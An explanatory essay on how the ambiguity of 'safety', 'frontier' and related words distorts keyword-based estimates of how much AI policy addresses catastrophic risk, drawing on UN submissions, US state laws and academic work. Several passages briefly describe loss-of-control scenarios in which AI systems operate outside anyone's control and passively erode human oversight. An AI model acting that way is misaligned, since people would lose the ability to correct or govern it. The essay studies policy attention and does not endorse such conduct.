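# What "safety", "security", "frontier" and "systemic risk" mean in AI policy, and how their ambiguity distorts estimates of attention to catastrophic risk

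## What is being counted, and why words are used to count it

AI policy consists of the laws, regulations, executive orders, standards and official strategies with which governments and international organisations try to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Part of it deals with catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass harm, such as many deaths, very large damage or loss of human control over AI. The rest deals with matters such as privacy, discrimination, fraud, public purchasing and research funding.

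People who want to know what share of AI policy documents deals with catastrophic risk rarely have time to read them all. Instead, they choose signal words, which are words or phrases they take as a sign that a document is about catastrophic risk, and count the documents that contain at least one. "Safety", "security", "frontier" and "systemic risk" are common choices. The resulting share is a keyword estimate. But each of these words also appears in documents about other subjects, such as chatbots and children, stolen data, research grants or bank failures, and a document can discuss catastrophe without using any of them, so the estimate can be far too high or far too low.

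### Why anyone wants the number

People usually measure attention to catastrophic risk to judge whether work on it is neglected. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, explains the reasoning in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*. It looks for problems that are big, solvable and neglected, because it thinks an extra person or dollar achieves more on problems that have received little attention. It considers engineered pandemics far more neglected than climate change, which receives over ten times the investment. It estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control (getting AI systems to do what people intend, and containing them when they do not).

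A headcount of researchers doesn't show whether governments have taken up the subject, so people look to documents for that. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2026) reported a count of the written submissions to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum. Almost none raised existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Segerie concluded that additional effort should go into advocacy rather than research, and disclosed running a think tank that does such advocacy.

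A wrong count can misdirect funding. If it is too high, funders may decide that governments are already dealing with catastrophic risk and put their money elsewhere. If it is too low, they may pay to warn officials who are already aware of the risk.

Even a correct count measures only how much documents discuss a risk, whereas people tend to ask how well the risk is governed. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, classified 684 US federal documents by the risks they cover and call what they measured "documentary attention". A risk that few AI documents mention may still fall under general law, state rules or private standards, and a long passage on a risk doesn't guarantee that anyone manages it well.

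### From a pile of documents to a percentage

A keyword estimate depends heavily on the choice of corpus, the set of documents to classify. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *The MIT AI Governance Map*, for instance, draws on AGORA, an archive of more than 1,000 AI laws, standards and similar documents, most of them from the United States. The archive includes proposals as well as enacted law. It mostly leaves out general laws that also apply to AI, and Hung and colleagues note that it may lack secret documents on national security. A share calculated from such a corpus describes what American officials and legislators write about AI in public, and is a poor guide to policy in Brazil or to what the Pentagon does.

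The remaining steps are mechanical. The researcher draws up a list of signal words, searches every document, counts each document once however often the word occurs, and divides by the size of the corpus. Segerie's team did this for 1,534 submissions, matching exact strings. A commenter then had a language model read every submission for concern about loss of control, catastrophic misalignment or similar, and Segerie went back over the 64 submissions that the team's own tool had tagged "AI pursuing its own goals". The results, all from one corpus, were these:

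| What the search or reading looked for | Submissions | Share of 1,534 |
|---|---|---|
| "cyber" | 518 | 34% |
| Biological risk | 32 | 2% |
| "superintelligence" | 15 | 1% |
| "artificial general intelligence" | 15 | 1% |
| "takeover" | 1 | 0.1% |
| Concern about loss of control or similar (commenter's reading) | 108 | 7% |
| Tag "AI pursuing its own goals" | 64 | 4% |
| Explicitly existential terms, among those 64 (Segerie's rereading) | about 9 | 0.6% |

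The commenter called the original figures misleading because many submissions discussed the danger without using the chosen terms. Segerie agreed that "takeover" was too narrow a term but stood by the claim that under 1% of submissions bring up existential risk, which is a smaller category than loss of control. Both can be right, because they were counting different things. A reader who saw only "0.1%" would think the subject much more neglected than a reader who saw only "7%".

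Searching for words does have advantages. It costs almost nothing, gives the same answer to everyone who repeats it, and is easy to criticise. The commenter, for example, could see at once which word had failed. Language models can now read documents cheaply too, but they make errors of their own. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which classifies its documents this way, found that the model tended to overstate how much attention documents gave to a risk. Somebody also still has to define what the model should look for.

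### Deciding what counts as catastrophic

The most obvious way to define catastrophic risk is by size, but the sizes used differ enormously. California's statute sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) marks a national-level event at $1.4 billion in economic damage, a figure taken from a US government risk assessment. One AI developer's safety framework describes "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, a description that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes and criticises as still vague. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reserves "catastrophic" for risks that threaten massive populations but allow eventual recovery. Its examples are the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe's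 population, and the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million people.

A low threshold is practical because governments already plan for events of that size, and enough documents address them to make a count worthwhile. The argument for a high threshold depends on what the count is for. 80,000 Hours argues that a nuclear war that kills everyone is about 1% worse for people alive today than one that kills 99%, but that it also prevents all later generations from existing. Someone who accepts that argument wants to find the documents about extinction or permanent collapse, and a count that starts at 50 casualties will make those hard to find among documents about industrial accidents. Policy documents seldom give a number, so the person classifying them has to judge how bad the harm could get, and a higher threshold makes that judgement rely more on guesswork.

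A definition based on the size of the harm leaves open who or what causes it. It can cover accidents only, or deliberate misuse as well. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes an MIT database that combines published lists of AI risks. An earlier version of the database sorted 1,612 risks by cause. The lists presented 34% as intentional and 35% as unintentional, and left the intention unclear for the rest. These are AI risks of every size, but the split suggests how much a definition could miss by leaving out one cause. The case for including misuse is that an engineered pathogen harms its victims just as much when someone releases it deliberately. But misuse also includes cyberattacks, most of which are far from catastrophic. Biological risk appears in 2% of the UN submissions and "cyber" in 34%, so counting every mention of hacking as catastrophic can multiply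 an analyst's estimate many times over.

Loss of control is hard to define by a threshold in deaths or dollars. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe it as AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". That could happen before anyone has died. *The Loss of Control Playbook* goes further and places existential catastrophe at the point where humanity loses control over its future in an absolute sense. A definition based only on casualties would miss the scenario that worries many researchers most, which is a good reason to list loss of control separately. But doing so adds another ambiguous phrase, since officials also write about "human control" when they mean that a clerk should check a benefits decision.

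Catastrophic harm can also build up slowly. Bengio and colleagues define "passive loss of control" as a scenario in which broad adoption of AI undermines human control through over-reliance, and 80,000 Hours ranks the use of AI to concentrate power among the most pressing problems. The result could be as bad as any sudden disaster, so leaving slow harm out because it has no date looks arbitrary. But once it is included, it is very hard to decide what else to count, because documents on job losses, dependence on chatbots and market concentration all describe something that might amount to a catastrophe after enough decades. The tidiest solution is to count slow harm separately, so that readers can include or exclude it.

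Figures from Hung and colleagues show how much the choice of categories can change an estimate of attention to catastrophic risk. They used a language model to classify documents under the 24 kinds of risk in the MIT database. Of the 684 federal documents, 38 (6%) mention AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, 112 (16%) mention risks in the category of cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, and 123 (18%) mention AI with dangerous capabilities. A document can fall under several categories, so an analyst who treats all three as catastrophic would get a share between 18%, if the categories overlap completely, and 40%, if they do not overlap at all. An analyst who counts only the first category would get 6%.

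The study separates brief mentions from what it calls good coverage, typically a paragraph or more with specific measures. Counting only good coverage reduces the 38 documents to 10, the 112 to 48 and the 123 to 40. This change in standard alone lowers the share of documents that address AI with its own goals from 6% to 1.5%.

No definition of catastrophic risk suits every purpose. A foundation that cares about extinction needs a high threshold and should expect a small count, while an emergency planner can reasonably set a much lower threshold. Any estimate must still include its definition, because otherwise nobody can say whether a given hit is right or wrong.

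### Right hits, wrong hits and misses

Suppose a corpus holds 100 documents, and careful readers agree that 10 of them deal with catastrophic risk. A search for one signal word finds 24 documents, including 8 of those 10. The other 16 are false positives, because they do not deal with catastrophic risk. The 2 relevant documents that the search missed are false negatives.

Three measures describe how well the search did:

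- Sensitivity is the share of the documents that do deal with catastrophic risk which the search catches. Here it is 8 out of 10.
- Specificity is the share of the documents that do not deal with it which the search correctly leaves out. There are 90 such documents and the search left out 74 of them, or 82%.
- Precision is the share of the documents caught that do deal with catastrophic risk. It is 8 out of 24, or one in three.

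The keyword estimate is 24%, but the true share is 10%. A specificity of 82% means that the keyword search wrongly counts 18% of documents on other subjects. Those documents are nine times as numerous in this corpus as the relevant ones, so the false positives outnumber the real cases. The overestimate is larger for rarer subjects.

Errors can also cancel out. Another word might catch 10 documents, only five of which belong in the count, and miss five others that do. The estimate would be 10%, which is correct, but the matched documents would mislead anyone who wanted to know which governments are acting. There is also no reason to expect the errors to cancel again in next year's documents.

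### How a word goes wrong

Many errors arise because a word has several senses. Here are four invented provisions, one for each signal word:

- "A provider of a companion chatbot shall publish a safety policy for users under the age of 16."
- "Each agency shall complete a security review before connecting an AI tool to its payroll records."
- "The ministry shall award up to 40 fellowships a year for frontier research on AI in agriculture."
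- "A credit union shall report its AI suppliers, so that the supervisor can track systemic risk among small lenders."

A search for the four words would count all of them, but they deal with child protection, confidential data, farming research and the finances of small lenders rather than catastrophe.

In real documents, writers sometimes use a signal word to argue against the concern it is supposed to reveal. In a submission to the UN consultation, the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) asked the Dialogue to move beyond a narrow focus on "AI safety" and address harms already under way, such as labour exploitation in data work and gender-based violence. CCG and GNI (2026), a research centre in Delhi and an alliance of technology companies and civil society groups, wanted it to move beyond "frontier risks like nuclear and biosecurity". Bryson (2026), in *Full response to the April 2026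 UN Consultation*, hoped for "no nonsense about how AI itself is an existential threat". Adding stronger words to the list would not exclude Bryson's remark, because it contains "existential threat". Whether a dismissal counts as attention depends on the definition, but it should not be counted together with calls for action. The commenter who reread the UN submissions kept sceptical and neutral mentions separate for this reason, and found that they came to under 1%.

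"Safety" can cover many subjects even within one publication. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and more than 100 experts worked on the 2026 edition. In that edition, Bengio and colleagues discuss scams and non-consensual intimate imagery, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable software, loss of control, the labour market, and the effect of companion apps on loneliness. Perhaps three of these eight subjects could meet a high threshold for catastrophe. In a foreword, India's minister for information technology ties AI safety in the Global South to inclusion and institutional readiness. An approving citation of the report in a policy document could refer to any of these subjects.

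A word count can also make the opposite error and miss concern that is expressed in other words. IHRB's *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* warns of potentially irreversible risks and of large-scale harm through accidents, malicious use or loss of control. The passage doesn't contain "existential", "catastrophic", "superintelligence" or "takeover". The commenter's model picked out an extract from South Korea's AI Safety Institute about tipping points after which regulation may come too late.

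Some authors avoid the words on purpose. Segerie describes a joint submission by about ten civil society organisations, most of which had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI. The text refers to "unacceptable risks" without naming any, because the organisations feared that officials who disagreed about a particular risk would stop reading. No keyword search will find the concern in that document, and a careful reader who did not know the signatories might miss it too.

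Specialists also use words for AI risks inconsistently. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of the MIT database, which contains 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks. The team found that the same word may describe different problems and different words may describe the same problem. Their 2024 paper gives "privacy" and "existential risks" as examples of terms that different classifications use inconsistently. Legislators, who often choose a word because colleagues can agree on it, are unlikely to be more consistent than specialists who set out to name and sort risks with care.

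A word's use can also change over time, which makes claims about trends especially unreliable. If "safety" covers fewer subjects this year than last, a steady count may conceal an increase in attention to catastrophe. If it covers more, the count may rise without any such increase. The scope of the *International AI Safety Report* changed within a year. The 2025 edition also dealt with bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues dropped these subjects from the 2026 edition and narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The title stayed the same, so a search for "AI safety" would have counted both editions without detecting the change.

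## Sorting the meanings of "safety"

"Safety" has at least six senses in AI policy, and only one of them concerns catastrophic risk. The surrounding text usually shows which sense the author meant, because it mentions who could get hurt, how, and which agency would step in.

### Six senses and the clues to each

In the engineering sense, which is older than AI, a machine is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of injuring people or damaging property. The EU AI Act uses "safety component" for a part whose failure would endanger people or property, such as software that controls a lift's brakes. The international standard IEC 61508 covers "functional safety", which means roughly that electrical and programmable equipment reliably performs the functions that protect people from harm. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) notes that carmakers have their own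 version, ISO 26262. Coders can recognise this sense by words such as "component" and "malfunction", or by the number of a standard. Most of these documents concern accidents far too small to be catastrophes, but an accident covered by a rule on nuclear power station controls could meet a threshold of 50 deaths, so the coder has to check which product the rule covers.

When "safety" means child protection, the typical text is a law on chatbots. The Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1297* (2026) creates a "Conversational AI Safety Act" with separate duties for operators whose users are minors. The words "minor", "parent", "self-harm" and "age verification" are good clues that a text uses "safety" in this sense.

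The best-known law of this kind shows how unreliable a word search can be on this subject. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have and publish a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind that user at least every three hours to take a break. From July 2027 they must report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, and anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

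Yet the word "safety" occurs in the bill only once, in a citation of California's "Health and Safety Code". The official summary at the top refers to making platforms "safer for users", which an exact search for "safety" would miss. Commentators use the word more freely. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* lists the suicide provisions under "Safety Protocols". A full-text search for "safety" would therefore find the commentary because it uses the word to describe the law's provisions, but would find the law only because it cites that code. A search of titles alone would find neither.

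Rules about what a system may show or tell people form a third group. Gluck and Fryc (2026) use the heading "Content Safety" in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, and their key mentions bans on showing minors sexually explicit material or content that promotes self-harm. Designers of tests for language models use "safety" in much the same way when they check for hate speech and offensive language. A list of forbidden material is a sign of this meaning, but the whole list is worth reading because the same rule may forbid both insults and instructions for making a chemical weapon.

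The consumer protection sense appears in an inquiry by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on "safety incidents", safeguards and privacy policies. The legal basis for the subpoenas points to this sense of "safety", but it doesn't establish how serious the incidents were. The FTC also uses its powers to protect children. In a press release on the California State Senate website, the sponsor of the companion-chatbot bill cited an earlier FTC investigation of seven technology companies over harm to children and teenagers.

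Laws on the most capable AI models use a very similar phrase with a different meaning. California and New York require the developers of such models to report "critical safety incidents" to regulators (Babwah Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*). An analyst who searched for "safety incidents" would group these laws with the FTC's inquiry.

"Public safety" normally refers to the work of police, fire and emergency services. *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* (Public Utility Center, University of Florida, 2026) uses it this way, as one of the areas in which a bill might apply, alongside health and education. But in the subtitle of Anderljung and colleagues' 2023 paper on regulating the most advanced models, "Managing emerging risks to public safety", the phrase refers to far larger dangers. A text that mentions patrols, emergency calls or crime is probably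 using the ordinary meaning.

The last meaning is catastrophic risk. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) describes an Illinois bill, SB 315, as "frontier AI safety legislation aimed at catastrophic risks". The most reliable signs of this meaning are the size of the harm and how it would come about, for example through weapons or loss of control. Regulatory tools are a poor sign because bills about other kinds of safety use them too. The Illinois bill requires third-party audits, but so does a pending California bill that Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists as "Companion chatbots: children's safety". The California bill also requires an annual risk assessment, so a coder who treated "audit" and "risk assessment" as signs of catastrophic risk would misclassify it.

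Some documents fit several senses. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1185* (2026), an act "relating to consumer protection", adopts a "Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act" and went to the committee on banking, commerce and insurance. An act of that name became law as part of *Legislative Bill 525* (2026), which also contains an Agricultural Data Privacy Act, so a search for "safety" would return a law whose opening sections are about farm data.

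### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli argue that this spread in the meaning of "safety" is a case of concept creep, the psychologist Nick Haslam's 2016 term for the gradual widening of words to do with harm. One of his examples is "bullying", which in the 1970s meant intentional, repeated aggression among children, aimed at someone with less power. The word later came to include milder cases, such as one-off or unintentional acts, which is vertical creep. It also came to include new kinds of case, such as adults shunning a colleague or people intimidating others online, which is horizontal creep.

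To show that the meaning of "safety" has shifted, Fearnley and Habli start from its definition in safety science, the discipline behind standards such as IEC 61508. There, a system is safe if it is free from unacceptable risk of harm, and risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Nobody can remove all risk, so people in each industry have to judge how much is acceptable. Only harm to human health, property or the environment counts, and "health" has mostly meant bodily injury and severe psychological damage such as trauma. A hiring tool would not be unsafe under this definition merely because it was biased.

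Fearnley and Habli's evidence of horizontal creep is that "safety" has come to include systemic injustice, meaning unfairness that institutions keep reproducing, and existential risk. Britain's AI Safety Institute, which has since dropped "safety" from its name, counted influence on democracy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination as relevant to safety. The discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit listed societal harms, including bias and disruption of labour markets, alongside misuse and loss of control. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, asked the government for an "expansive" definition of safety, in which it included poor working conditions in the AI supply chain. Fearnley and Habli consider existential risk a different kind of concern from ordinary injury because it includes the loss of humanity's ability to shape its own future.

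Fearnley and Habli argue that vertical creep has lowered the threshold for harm to health. Researchers now propose testing language models for their effect on users' emotional wellbeing, and link safety to anxiety, loneliness and dependence on chatbots. Fearnley and Habli also cite the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative systems, but the wording they quote, which refers to "physical or psychological harm", comes from the 2021 draft. The adopted Act requires "significant harm", so it is weaker evidence of a lower threshold than they suggest.

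They attribute the creep mainly to the technology. Older safety-critical systems followed fixed rules in a single setting, and engineers could list most of the ways they might fail. A chatbot can talk to millions of people about anything and adapt to each of them, so it can cause kinds of harm that reactor engineers never had to consider. This explanation is plausible for emotional harm from chatbots, but it explains less about bias, which people also complained of in much simpler software.

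A larger gap in the argument is that Fearnley and Habli don't measure how often people used the word in each sense from year to year. They only compare an engineering definition with selected statements about AI, and they acknowledge in a footnote that this comparison also covers the change of context from safety in general to AI safety. Some of what they call creep may therefore be two groups using one word differently at the same time. The distinction matters for measuring trends. False positives should increase with the date of a document if one group's meaning is drifting. If two groups have different meanings, a document's author is a better clue than its date to whether it is a false positive.

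Fearnley and Habli see both benefits and costs in the creep, and don't decide whether it is good or bad overall. A wider concept encourages people to look for more kinds of harm and to notice how they interact. It may also improve safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Since "safe" no longer has an obvious meaning, the developer has to state which harms the argument covers. Developers may not do this, though, and could just as well exploit the vagueness by writing safety cases about the easy harms.

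The ambiguity leads to quarrels over what the field is for. After the 2023 summit, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to asking the US agency for workplace safety to also deal with discrimination and retrain laid-off workers. Other researchers resent the association with existential risk. Fearnley and Habli also mention "safetywashing", in which a company presents a general improvement in its model as progress on safety. They advise researchers and policymakers to state which concept of safety they are using, but few legislators do this.

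### The term "AI safety" began with existential risk

Fearnley and Habli treat existential risk as an addition to the meaning of "safety". The term "AI safety" developed in roughly the opposite order, starting with existential risk and later taking in other harms.

People worried about uncontrollable machines long before the subject had this name. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces the worry from early speculation about machines that could design better machines to the institutes of the 2000s. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build advanced AI safely, and wrote about "Friendly AI", or AI benevolent towards humanity. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2012. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005.

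The phrase "AI safety" may date from 2011. University of Louisville's *Heading off catastrophe* credits the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy with coining it, and Lifeboat Foundation's *2025 Guardian Award Winner coined the term "AI safety"* (2025) traces it to his publication *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*. The university employs Yampolskiy and the foundation was giving him an award, so neither is a neutral source on who used the phrase first. The publication's title uses the language of engineering for a subject that Yampolskiy connects with keeping superintelligent machines under control.

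Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find that people have tended to define AI safety by catastrophic risk since the phrase was first used. Their evidence for the early period is a statement by MIRI about AI systems whose incentives "catastrophically conflict with what we actually want". One organisation's statement is weak evidence about a whole field, but *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) gives a similar history, in which AI safety formed around fears that AI could endanger humans and society at large.

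The meaning then widened. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini credit with setting the field's early technical agenda. It deals with "unintended and harmful behavior" that results from poor design, a description that fits a faulty household robot as well as a superintelligence. Some people worried mainly about extinction began to look for a narrower term. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) used "existential safety" and explicitly set aside many other safety and social issues. In an online discussion, *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety?*, a participant reported that Yudkowsky favoured "AI alignment" because "AI safety" had come to include other ethical and security concerns. A college teacher in the same discussion preferred "AI safety" because students new to the subject found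 it far clearer.

The older sense never disappeared. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote a 2024 study of the field by Ahmed and colleagues, which found that its practitioners generally want to prevent "catastrophic long-term events". Engineers who used "safety" to mean preventing injuries and damage now find that the term also covers extinction, while people who used it to mean preventing extinction find that it also covers bias and chatbots. Search hits for "AI safety" in a MIRI paper and "safety" in a rule on medical devices already had little to do with each other in 2015, and an analyst who combined them would have made much the same mistake then as now.

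Academic journals also show that several meanings existed side by side. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed the research literature by searching two databases for papers on AI or machine learning with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. The search, run on 1 November 2023, and citations followed from 11 influential papers yielded 2,783 papers after duplicates were removed. After reading the abstracts and then the full texts, the reviewers kept 383, or 14%. They dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, that showed no clear need for safe AI algorithms, or that were too specific to one application. The last criterion removed some papers that were about safety, so 14% understates the precision of the search. Even so, careful readers may reject a large share of the papers a keyword search finds.

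Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the 383 papers into eight types of risk. The largest group deals with noise and outliers, meaning messy or unusual data that make a system fail. The smallest deals with undesirable behaviour and includes the papers that directly discuss existential risk. They conclude that AI safety research is much broader than its reputation suggests.

The conclusion is sound, but their method exaggerates it. The search term "robust" brings in many papers about noisy data whose authors might never have called their work AI safety. The review also leaves out most papers that had not been peer-reviewed, and all discussions on the websites LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the writing on existential risk appears. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these omissions. Someone who searched only those two websites would probably reach the opposite conclusion about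 what "AI safety" usually means.

### What AI companies put under "safety"

Policymakers often take their vocabulary from AI companies, which publish a great deal on safety. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, studied 75 of these publications from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each company's website for seven words (harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation), collected the top 25 results per company, and screened out duplicates, marketing and work by outside authors. The final set had 38 updates on policies, committees and the like, 28 opinion or perspective pieces, and 9 help and research pages. They finished collecting data in July 2025.

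They then used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how a text establishes authority and distributes responsibility. Two of them developed the coding scheme by working through samples independently and comparing results, and one coded the full set.

The subjects they found range from routine business matters to the end of civilisation. OpenAI assures business customers that it does not train its models on their data by default, while Google is concerned about bias and false information, and Anthropic about biological weapons. Google illustrates the problem of badly specified goals with a cleaning robot that hides dirt under the carpet. A coder who took this example literally would classify it as a product defect, but researchers fear the same problem on a much larger scale.

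De and colleagues also found that the companies describe safety as a duty they share with users, governments and civil society, but rarely make clear who answers for harm that has already happened. They welcome some regulation, provided it is light. Anthropic wanted rules to be "as surgical as possible", and Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law. The companies present safety as work that never ends, because no laboratory can predict everything people will do with a model. They also compare AI to nuclear power and aviation, which suggests both that it is very dangerous and that experts can manage the danger.

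De and colleagues argue that these documents strengthen the companies' claim to be the natural guardians of AI, though other readers could see ordinary caution in the same passages. The main limitation for estimating attention to catastrophic risk is that they don't report how many of the 75 documents discuss each kind of harm. They also adopted a broad idea of safety before they began and searched for six words besides "safety", so some of the variety they found comes from the study's design. Even so, their examples show that a policymaker who takes the term "AI safety" from a company could be taking on a meaning that covers anything from data handling to bioweapons.

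### Whether the breadth is a fault

People who want precise names argue that using one word for so many problems makes it hard to tell whether anyone is working on the worst of them. Burden et al. define "AI existential safety" as preventing AI from posing risks at least comparable to human extinction in moral significance, which excludes biased hiring tools without implying that they are unimportant. In another online discussion, *An intervention to shape policy dialogue*, one participant wanted to keep AI safety separate from the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, because progress on the first might not help with the second. Another replied that AI safety should include both.

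A precise definition of safety doesn't always separate large harms from small ones. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) distinguishes safety from security by limiting it to harm that arises without an attacker, but that still covers harms ranging from immediate failures to existential dangers. The paper also suggests that the severity of possible disasters helped to make "AI safety" a prominent and broad term. If so, the people most worried about catastrophe helped to popularise a term that now makes it hard to tell how much attention catastrophe gets.

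Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh defend a plural meaning of "AI safety". They argue that equating it with existential risk may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, lead the public to think that the field deals only with extinction, and turn people who doubt predictions of extinction against safety measures in general. The last drawback should matter even to those who care only about catastrophe, since legally required tests for ordinary failures can also reveal dangerous ones. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh say explicitly that they don't want to diminish work on existential risk.

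Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose that research belongs to AI safety exactly when it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. They call this the Safety Conception and compare it with two rivals. The Catastrophic Conception restricts the field to catastrophic risks from future systems, and the Engineering Conception restricts it to the methods of safety engineering.

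They judge each definition by whether it explains what the field's typical projects have in common, and whether using it would reduce harm. On the first test, they argue that the Catastrophic Conception divides the field arbitrarily, because most technical work uses present-day models and the same causes produce small and large harms. For example, a language model can write both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because it learned from text containing both. The Engineering Conception would exclude theoretical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power, which has been central to the field.

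On the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a narrow definition would exclude experts on present harms from political debates on AI safety. It would also let companies talk about distant catastrophes while resisting rules that would bind them now. They want AI companies to stop running separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Their definition still leaves out work whose main aim isn't preventing harm, such as seeking justice for people whom AI has already harmed or developing new forms of political representation.

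Catastrophic risk might get less attention in such a broad field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority. They argue that work on catastrophic risk should come first only if it reduces harm more than other work does, and that in that case it still would. They suspect that other work reduces harm at least as much.

This answer holds only if people can compare the merits. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves note that research on existing systems is much easier to carry out and assess than research on future ones. A funder choosing between a measurable reduction in toxic language and a speculative reduction in the chance of disaster may well choose the first because it is measurable. Someone who thinks preventing disaster matters far more has good reason to want a separate name and budget for that work.

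An analyst can accept the inclusive definition of AI safety and still need a narrow category to count documents on mass harm. That count does not depend on whether bias should belong to AI safety, which is a question about how to organise the field. But if Harding and Kirk-Giannini persuade policymakers to adopt the inclusive definition, the word "safety" will become a worse signal of catastrophic risk than it is now. Precise terms would help only if the people who write policy documents used them, and the UN submissions suggest that few do.

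### How many "safety" hits are about chatbots and children

US state legislatures illustrate the size of the problem well because they produce so many bills. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* counts under 200 AI bills in 2023, over 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025. The published counts are grouped by subject, so an analyst has to infer what a search for "safety" would return.

In its preliminary review of more than 1,000 bills from 2025, the Public Utility Center, University of Florida found these to be the five most common themes:

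| Theme | Bills introduced in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Government use and oversight of AI | 223 |
| Consumer protection | 113 |
| Transparency and labelling | 91 |
| Child safety | 72 |
| Biometrics and deepfakes | 64 |

Catastrophic risk is not on the list. The team's own name for one theme contains "safety", and that theme is about children.

In 2026 chatbots drew more activity from state legislators than any other AI subject. Babwah Brennen, who directs a centre on technology policy at New York University, counted 109 AI laws that states had enacted by 1 July. Legislators had introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots and enacted 14, eight in states under full Republican control and six in states under full Democratic control. The parties disagree mainly about age verification and parental supervision, on which Republican-backed bills tend to be stricter. Gluck and Fryc, who track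 only bills that expressly cover chatbots, count 98 in 34 states.

Bills on frontier models, the most capable AI systems, are much rarer. Babwah Brennen found that a handful of states had introduced them in 2026 and that only Illinois had passed one. Connecticut adopted only one part of the California and New York laws, the protection for whistleblowers at companies that develop these models.

The effect is visible even in a short list from WashU Law, the law school of Washington University in St. Louis. Of the six state measures it lists under the heading "Safety", five deal with chatbots or mental health, and one, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, deals with frontier models. Only New York's act and the chatbot laws of Idaho and Nebraska have "Safety" in their titles.

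The next table compares this list with Babwah Brennen's figures. The last two rows assume that a search for "safety" returns all companion-chatbot and frontier-model laws, and nothing else.

| Measures caught | On frontier models | On chatbots or mental health | Share on frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| WashU Law's "Safety" list | 1 | 5 | 17% |
| Same list, "Safety" in the title | 1 | 2 | 33% |
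| Laws of 2025 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Laws of 2026, to July, with Illinois | 1 | 14 | 7% |

If frontier-model laws represent attention to catastrophic risk, the last column is the precision of the search. For 2026 the search would catch 15 laws, or about 14% of the AI laws enacted that year, when the true share is about 1%. Comparing years is even more misleading. "Safety" laws rose from four to 15, so an analyst might conclude that attention to catastrophic risk had almost quadrupled, although the number of frontier-model laws fell from two to one.

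The assumption behind these figures could make the precision too low or too high. Some chatbot laws may not contain the word "safety", and leaving them out would raise the precision. But laws on policing, health insurance or product defects may well contain it, which would lower the precision. The 2025 row also leaves out child-safety laws that are not about companion chatbots. The Florida team counted 17 child-safety bills that passed in 2025 in the seven most active states, and adding them would cut the 2025 precision from 50% to about 10%.

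Federal policy may push the figures further in the same direction. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws that he considered too burdensome, but the order listed child safety as a subject states should remain free to regulate. Babwah Brennen thinks this may have helped steer legislators towards the subject. A state legislator who wants an AI bill to survive now has a reason to present it as a child-safety measure, whatever else is in it.

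## Sorting the meanings of "security"

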